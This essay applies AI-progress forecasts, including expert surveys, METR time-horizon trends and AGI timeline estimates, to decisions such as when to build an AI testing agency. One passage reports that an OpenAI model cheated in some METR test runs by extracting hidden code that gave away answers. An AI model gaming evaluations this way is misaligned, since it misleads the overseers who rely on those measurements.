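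### Published probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid progress

The same survey collected probabilities that can be compared with the equal shares. Between October 2025 and February 2026, 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with outstanding records and 401 members of the public estimated how likely each of three scenarios was to be the closest match to the world in 2030.

Even in the slow scenario, as Wladawsky-Berger (2026) summarises it, AI can write a literature review as well as a capable PhD student and handle half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can complete coding tasks that would take a person five days and run research laboratories with some supervision. In the rapid scenario, it outperforms everyone at many tasks, can run a business as well as a competent chief executive, and controls robots that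 do nearly all household and industrial work faster than people.

On average, the economists gave the moderate scenario 47 per cent and the rapid one 14 per cent, leaving 39 per cent for the slow one. The AI experts gave the slow scenario 38 per cent, the public 41 per cent and the outstanding forecasters 45 per cent.

A separate expert panel, the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP, seemed to expect faster progress. *Introducing LEAP* gave the panel's average figures as 28 per cent for slow progress and 23 per cent for rapid, leaving 49 per cent for moderate. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), pointed out that the question had asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030, but the Institute had reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios themselves.

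This is a serious objection. A panelist might be certain that 2030 will fall near the border between moderate and rapid progress, and expect her colleagues to divide evenly over what to call it. She would answer 50 per cent for each, although she is uncertain only about the label. Another panelist who thinks the world is equally likely to be clearly moderate or clearly rapid would give the same answer. The LEAP figures are therefore weaker evidence about AI progress than they seem. The Institute later reworded its report to describe them as expected shares of the panel.

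With that caution, the table applies each set of figures to P and Q. It matches slow, moderate and rapid progress to the three British trajectories and splits the figure for moderate progress equally between Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy. The OECD's stall and slowdown and the appliedAI Institute's plateau all count as slow. The last column shows how many times as bad a failure in Take-Off would have to be for the two policies to tie.

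| Source of the weights | Slow | Middle | Rapid | P succeeds | Q succeeds | Tie if Take-Off failure is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count of the five British scenarios | 40% | 40% | 20% | 60% | 40% | 2 times as bad |
| Equal weight on the three trajectories | 33% | 33% | 33% | 50% | 50% | equally bad |
| Count of the OECD's four scenarios | 50% | 25% | 25% | 62.5% | 37.5% | 2 times as bad |
| Economists | 39% | 47% | 14% | 62.5% | 37.5% | 2.8 times as bad |
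| LEAP panel | 28% | 49% | 23% | 52.5% | 47.5% | 1.2 times as bad |
| appliedAI Institute | 5% | 50% | 45% | 30% | 70% | 0.1 times as bad |

The last column is the probability of the slow trajectory divided by that of the rapid one. Each policy fails in half of the middle trajectory, so that trajectory cancels out and Q is better whenever k × P(rapid) > P(slow).

Counting the British scenarios gives shares of 40, 40 and 20 per cent, which are close to the economists' 39, 47 and 14. This is only weak support for counting. The Office did not base its choice of two slow scenarios on a belief that slow progress had a 40 per cent chance, and the appliedAI Institute's figures reverse the ranking.

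The categories also match only roughly. AI writes nearly all code in the British Slow Burn scenario, so survey respondents might call that world moderate, in which case the economists' 39 per cent is too low for Slow Burn. Their 14 per cent may also be too low for the British Take-Off scenario, because their rapid scenario requires very capable robots and Take-Off does not. The appliedAI Institute gives 5 per cent to a plateau that allows only marginal improvement, and 45 per cent to an accelerated projection that only makes very powerful systems possible. These two figures would probably be closer together under the economists' definitions.

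Splitting the middle trajectory's probability equally between Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy is another hidden weighting. With the economists' figures, Q's chance of success would be 14 per cent if all of that probability went to Augmented Growth, but 61 per cent if it all went to Transformation Economy. The survey doesn't determine the split, because it asked about capabilities and the two scenarios differ mainly in what happens to jobs. The economists would probably favour Augmented Growth, because even with rapid progress they expected the share of Americans in the labour force to fall only from 62.6 per cent in 2025 to 59.1 per cent in 2030.

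Published probabilities can also go out of date, as scenario lists do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a greater impact by 2040 than they had nine months earlier. They also predicted the length of the software tasks, measured by the time an expert would need, that AI could complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of 2026. Their median answers were about three and a half hours. In May, before the survey closed, the research group METR reported a model that could already manage tasks of three hours and six minutes.

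Mother Jones, in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), described a larger shift that November. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the AI company Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't properly check the estimate. Several forecasters nevertheless brought their dates forward. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, gave a somewhat under 50 per cent chance that AI able to fully automate AI research will arrive in 2027. Someone with that view could easily give the British Take-Off scenario more than the one-in-three chance at which Q overtakes P, although the scenario isn't the same as the arrival of such a system.

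If the department thinks a failure in Take-Off is at least three times as bad as any other, all six rows of the table favour Q. Officials may then need to agree more on how bad that failure would be than on which forecast to trust. They can estimate some of the harm from the cost of leaving millions of people without an income. If they also include a chance that AI causes human extinction, they need another probability, which has much less evidence to support it.

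*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay reposted in October 2026, argues against using such figures on the grounds that they don't come from a validated model or method and that a government must be able to explain to the public the probabilities it acts on. The essay doesn't reject forecasting in general, and one of its two authors advises LEAP. The department could accept this argument and leave extinction out of its calculation. It could still choose Q on the economists' figures if it thought mass unemployment without support was three times as bad as an unnecessary income scheme.

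## AI timelines and takeoff speeds as sampled quantities

An analyst who distrusts a count of five published scenarios could use RDM and have a computer generate thousands of AI futures from ranges for quantities such as the speed of AI progress, as water planners do with droughts. She has to tell the computer how to draw each number, and two methods that sound equally neutral can produce very different pass shares. The pass share can still look more objective than a count of five scenarios because nobody picks the futures one by one.

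### A policy that takes three years

Suppose a government plans an agency to test the most advanced AI systems before release. Passing the law, hiring staff and building secure laboratories will take three years. Ministers want the agency running before AI can complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a year.

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a system's 50 per cent time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that the system completes half the time. To estimate it, METR times skilled people and runs AI systems on the same tasks, fits a curve showing how a system's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not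 how long the system works on them. AI systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

Suppose the best systems now have a horizon of 16 hours. A year of full-time work is about 2,000 hours, so the horizon has to double seven times (16 × 2⁷ = 2,048). If each doubling takes d months, the agency is ready in time when

7d ≥ 36, or d ≥ 5.14.

In January, METR (2026) published three estimates of the doubling time, each measured from a different starting year. The horizon doubled about every 89 days since 2024, every 131 days since 2023, and every 196 days since 2019, a figure METR rounds to seven months. A range of 3 to 7 months covers all three.

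If the analyst draws the doubling time evenly from this range, the agency is ready in time in

(7 − 5.14) / (7 − 3) = 46 per cent of futures.

Her colleague prefers to think in doublings per year. Doubling times of 7 and 3 months correspond to 1.71 and 4 doublings a year, and the agency is ready if there are no more than 7/3, or 2.33. If he draws the number of doublings per year evenly, the agency is ready in

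(2.33 − 1.71) / (4 − 1.71) = 27 per cent of futures.

Both analysts use the same range, policy and deadline. But she puts a quarter of her futures between 3 and 4 months and another quarter between 6 and 7, while he puts 44 per cent in the first interval and 12.5 per cent in the second. The two analysts of water demand, who started from growth rates and doubling times, disagreed for the same reason. Generating more futures wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because with 10,000 draws the typical random error in each score is only about half a percentage point.

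The analysts could compromise by sampling the logarithm of the doubling time evenly. The answer is then 36 per cent whether they start from doubling times or doublings per year. But this treats a doubling time between 3 and 4.6 months as being as likely as one between 4.6 and 7, and they have no evidence for that.

Ministers can avoid the choice by using the break-even doubling time of 5.14 months, which is longer than two of METR's three estimates. An official who expects the trend since 2024 to continue should expect seven doublings to take about 20 months, while one who trusts the trend since 2019 should expect 45. They disagree about which years are the better guide, and counting sampled futures provides no evidence on that question.

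### The starting point and the trend

METR's three figures describe past trends, and METR did not offer them as the ends of a probability distribution. Even rounding the ends of the range affects the two scores, which drop from 46 and 27 per cent to 37 and 21 per cent if the range runs from exactly 88.6 to 196.5 days.

The starting point is also uncertain. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns that "measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite". METR added the warning in May 2026, along with its result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. To locate a system's horizon, METR needs tasks that the system fails, and few tasks in its suite were hard enough. In January the suite contained 31 tasks that would take people at least eight hours, and METR had measured human times for only five of them.

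The resulting estimates can be very rough. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's confidence interval for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, ran from 5 to 66 hours. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that gave away the answer.

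METR has since added much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a work week and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If these second-hand figures are right, fewer than six doublings remain, and they would take about 20 months.

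The table shows the agency's pass share for different starting points, with the same range of 3 to 7 months.

| Horizon today | Doublings to a work-year | Break-even doubling time | Ready, with even draws of doubling time | Ready, with even draws of doublings per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 8.7 | 4.1 months | 71% | 52% |
| 16 hours | 7.0 | 5.1 months | 46% | 27% |
| 40 hours | 5.7 | 6.3 months | 16% | 8% |
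| 66 hours | 5.0 | 7.3 months | 0% | 0% |

The first and last rows use the endpoints of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6. These endpoints are less likely than the values between them, but they show how much the pass share depends on a quantity the analysts had treated as known.

The choice of tasks may matter even more. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's tasks are unrealistic and that it timed a small, biased sample of people. Ramez Naam makes a related criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from AI companies. He says AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on real research tasks that take a person about nine minutes at Google or 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools.

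Going from 16 minutes to a work-year takes about 13 doublings. Even at three months per doubling, that would take more than three years, so the agency would be ready in every future. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because an 80 per cent success rate is a stricter standard than 50 per cent. But Naam also finds that the length of OpenAI's real tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend, which would give the agency even more time.

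The figures ministers should use depend on what they want the agency to prevent. Real research often requires judgement, and METR's new tests support Naam's view that AI is weaker there. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. But an AI system may not need good research judgement to break into a computer network. If ministers are mainly worried about cyberattacks, METR's well-defined tasks, some of which involve cybersecurity, are probably more relevant.

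Both analysts also assumed that the doubling time stays constant within each future. If each doubling instead takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, seven doublings take only 5.2 times as long as the first. If the analyst then draws the length of the first doubling uniformly between 3 and 7 months, the agency is ready in 2 per cent of futures. With the same draw, if each doubling takes 10 per cent longer than the one before, the agency is ready in 80 per cent.

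METR found in 2025 that a constant doubling time fitted the data much better than a curve with ever-faster growth. But Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. A single jump caused by a new kind of model needn't lead to further acceleration, but if AI is speeding up AI research, each advance may speed up the next.

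### Why arrival and takeoff may be linked

So far the agency has had only one deadline, but other policies depend on both when human-level AI arrives and how quickly much more capable systems follow. An analyst who samples these two quantities independently makes the same kind of assumption as one who varies river flow and water demand independently.

Suppose an international agreement on AI will take five years to negotiate and must be in force before AI far surpasses human ability. Human-level AI arrives in either two or six years, with even odds. Takeoff then lasts either one or four years, also with even odds. The agreement comes too late only if human-level AI arrives in two years and takeoff lasts one.

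| How arrival and takeoff are related | Agreement is ready |
|---|---|
| Independent | 75% |
| Early arrival always brings fast takeoff | 50% |
| Early arrival always brings slow takeoff | 100% |

The odds for arrival and for takeoff are the same in every row.

Forecasters disagree about whether early artificial general intelligence (AGI) tends to go with a fast or a slow takeoff. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes several common positions. One group expects bigger versions of today's systems to reach AGI by the early 2030s, and expects AI to speed up its own development from there. A second group thinks AI needs new methods, places AGI in the mid-2030s or 2040s, and expects a gradual takeoff. If these are the main possibilities, early arrival and fast takeoff tend to go together.

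By contrast, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested in his 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* that shorter timelines were more likely to bring a slower takeoff because there would be less of a "compute overhang", meaning computing power that developers could suddenly put to use. If human-level AI arrives when chips are scarce, its developers can't immediately run millions of copies. Since 2023 companies have built far more computing capacity, which probably weakens this argument without refuting it.

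Sarma and colleagues point out that someone can also expect AGI soon and a gradual takeoff after it. Others think shortages of hardware, data or new ideas will slow progress however much AI helps with research. Definitions of takeoff also differ. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures it by the time between human-level AI and superintelligence. The AI researcher Paul Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. AI could improve rapidly inside a laboratory while the economy hardly changes, so takeoff could be fast by Bostrom's definition and slow by Christiano's.

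METR's study of Anthropic is the most direct recent evidence of a link. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks could be 1.3 to 3 times as fast as before. With great uncertainty, it attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, but it was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that rising spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration.

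If METR is right, AI is already speeding up AI research, and the same process that may produce a fast takeoff is bringing the start of takeoff closer. An analyst could represent this by sampling how much AI speeds up research and using that figure to calculate both when human-level AI arrives and how fast takeoff is. She would still have to decide how to sample the speed-up, but a critic could at least compare her choice with evidence from the companies. If Imas and Garicano are right, AI may be improving faster mainly because companies are spending more, which is weaker evidence about what will happen after human-level AI arrives.

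### Planning without agreed odds

Sarma and colleagues doubt that planners should wait for forecasters to settle such questions. Language models drafted most of their report, under the direction of researchers who revised it and checked its facts. The report endorses no forecast and recommends using forecasts to build scenarios instead of planning around a single date. It advises planners to concentrate on scenarios that are plausible, consequential and hard to prepare for. It compares these to a crisis over Taiwan, which calls for thorough planning even if people think it unlikely.

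This advice relies on a judgement that some scenarios are too implausible to plan for, and it uses stakes to choose among the rest, but it doesn't require a pass share or equal odds. A defence ministry may prepare for an unlikely war because losing would be terrible, but it doesn't prepare for every terrible event imaginable.

Sarma and colleagues also recommend agreeing on signs that would make planners reassess their assumptions, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks without help. This could save money, since a government wouldn't have to pay for every preparation in advance. But a sign is useful only if it leaves enough time to act. Suppose ministers start building the testing agency when AI can complete a four-week project, or about 160 hours of work. The horizon then has to double 3.7 more times to reach a work-year. With doubling times of 3 to 7 months, that takes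 between 11 and 26 months, so the agency, which takes three years to build, is late in every future.

The report warns against treating such signs as automatic "trip wires", because thresholds are hard to specify in advance and people dispute their significance when AI crosses them. AI systems have already passed professional exams and reached the top of tests meant to last for years, but no single result has dramatically changed policy. Sarma and colleagues want governments to wait for evidence of job losses before activating some economic measures, but to build the capacity to respond beforehand, because benefit systems and retraining programmes take years to set up. Governments can make this distinction using lead times, without knowing an exact arrival date.

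Their chapter on costs considers a common argument for assuming that AI will arrive soon. If it arrives in the early 2030s and governments aren't ready, the harm could be severe. If it doesn't arrive until 2050, governments that prepared early will have built testing laboratories and trained staff sooner than necessary, but both will still be useful. Suppose the loss from being caught unprepared is 20 times the loss from preparing too early, and preparation fully prevents the harm. Preparing is then worthwhile if the probability of early arrival is above 1 in 21, so someone who puts it at 10 per cent and someone who puts it at 60 per cent can agree to prepare.

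Sarma and colleagues also give the objections. Early regulation can favour large companies that can afford to comply, and nobody can count the inventions it discourages. Taken to extremes, they note, the argument could justify almost any amount of precaution. This is a serious weakness if planners refuse to discuss likelihood, because someone can always describe a worse disaster. For security policy, the report nevertheless recommends assuming "the shorter of plausible timelines", on the grounds that being unprepared would be much worse than preparing early. Without the word "plausible", this rule would require governments to prepare for AGI next week.

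David Frelinger and Karl Mueller, also at RAND, try to depend less on timing in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026). They urge the United States to avoid strategic disaster on the way to AGI "regardless of the course it takes". They recommend making the country's AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. A measure that helps on every course can be justified without assigning odds to the courses, but the government still has to decide how much of its budget to spend on it.

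Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* lists uncertain timelines among its basic assumptions. The researchers found it plausible that powerful AI would arrive by 2030, and wanted an "anytime" approach they could put into practice quickly if necessary. They therefore focused on safety measures that developers can easily add to their existing methods.

In the example, this means setting up the agency in less than three years. If each doubling takes at least three months, seven take at least 21 months, so an agency that ministers could set up in 21 months would be ready in every future in the range. It would score 100 per cent however the analysts sampled the doubling time from that range. The result would still depend on the starting point and on the judgement that doublings won't take less than three months. Ministers may also have to accept a weaker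 agency, just as a company that favours safety measures it can adopt quickly may neglect slower research that would work better.

Some preparations can't be shortened much. The philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse argued in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI able to accelerate research could compress a century of technological progress into a few years. Societies would then have to make a series of hard-to-reverse decisions quickly, such as how to control new weapons or who may claim resources in space. They accept that some of these problems can wait until advanced AI can help, but want work to begin now on those where the chance to act may pass before then.

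This is a good reason to start slow work early, and it doesn't depend on a particular year. But someone who thought an intelligence explosion had a one-in-a-million chance of happening in her lifetime would probably spend the money on something else. The argument relies on very high stakes and, like the other recommendations, on a rough judgement of likelihood.

### Forecasts of arrival

People who want planners to state odds can reply that forecasts of AGI already exist and that forecasters revise them. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, moved his estimate for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030, according to Sarma and colleagues. The median Metaculus forecast for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, and to October 2032 by July 2026. A government that plans as if nobody knew anything ignores this information. Metaculus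 also has a good record on resolved questions, which is some reason to trust its methods.

Nobody has a track record of predicting AGI itself, and the forecasts differ by decades. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 update, the median expert's date for AGI was 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100.

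Definitions account for part of the gap. Sarma and colleagues note that Metaculus sets a lower bar than many common definitions of AGI. When the 2023 survey asked about machines taking over all human jobs instead of outperforming people at every task, the median date moved from 2047 to 2116. Replacing every worker could reasonably take decades after AI can do every task, but 69 years is a long time, and Sarma and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the wording of the questions. They add that people in the same organisation who look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

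The forecasts have also moved a long way. Only a year earlier, the survey's median date for outperforming people at every task had been 2060. It is right to revise a forecast when evidence arrives, but a date that moves by 13 years in one year is a poor basis for a three-year programme. Shorter-term forecasts can also be wrong. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, whereas METR's range starts at 1.3.

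Sarma and colleagues rate the robustness of specific dates as low and that of the general shift towards earlier dates as high. The shift is probably real evidence, but the methods aren't fully independent, since forecasters read one another's work and respond to the same new models.

### Whether the forecasts change the decision

The disagreement matters to ministers only if it changes what they should do. Suppose they can start building the agency at the start of 2027 and finish at the start of 2030, or wait three years and finish in 2033. The table treats each central date as certain and as the date by which ministers need the agency.

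| Forecast | Central date | Start in 2027 | Start in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, original | About 2027 | Too late | Too late |
| Kokotajlo, revised | About 2030 | Borderline | Too late |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | October 2032 | In time | Three months late |
| AI researchers, every task | 2047 | In time | In time |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | 2050 | In time | In time |
| AI researchers, every job | 2116 | In time | In time |

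Starting now does at least as well as waiting on every forecast, but it costs more, because ministers pay for three extra years of an agency they may not need yet. On the last three forecasts, they could wait and save the money. They could also save it on Kokotajlo's original forecast, because the agency would not be ready even if they started now.

This comparison gives too much importance to the central dates, since each forecaster also thinks earlier and later dates possible. What matters is the probability p that AI reaches the critical level between the beginning of 2030 and the beginning of 2033. Starting now helps only in that case. Before 2030 both agencies are late, and after 2033 both are ready. If c is the extra cost of starting now and L is the harm that a working agency would prevent, ministers should start now when

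p × L > c.

The 2023 survey gives a rough value for p. The researchers surveyed gave machines a 10 per cent chance of outperforming people at every task by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. If the 40 percentage points between those dates are spread evenly, the three-year window gets 6, or 2 a year. At a probability of 6 per cent, starting now is worthwhile if the harm is more than about 17 times the extra cost. The true probability for this window could be higher, because AI may be able to complete year-long software tasks well before it can outperform people at everything.

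A forecaster whose central date is in 2032 might put 30 per cent of her probability in the window. For her, starting now is worthwhile if the harm is more than about three times the extra cost. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that AI will reach the critical level before 2030 might put only 4 per cent in the window, so the harm would have to be more than 25 times the extra cost.

If ministers think a dangerous release would do harm worth 100 times the cost of starting early, all three forecasters should tell them to start now. If ministers put the harm at only ten times that cost, only the forecaster with a central date in 2032 should. The surveyed researchers would wait because they think there is probably time. The person who expects AI before 2030 would reject the agency because it takes three years to set up and will probably be too late. That person would want ministers to spend the money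 on something they can finish in a year.
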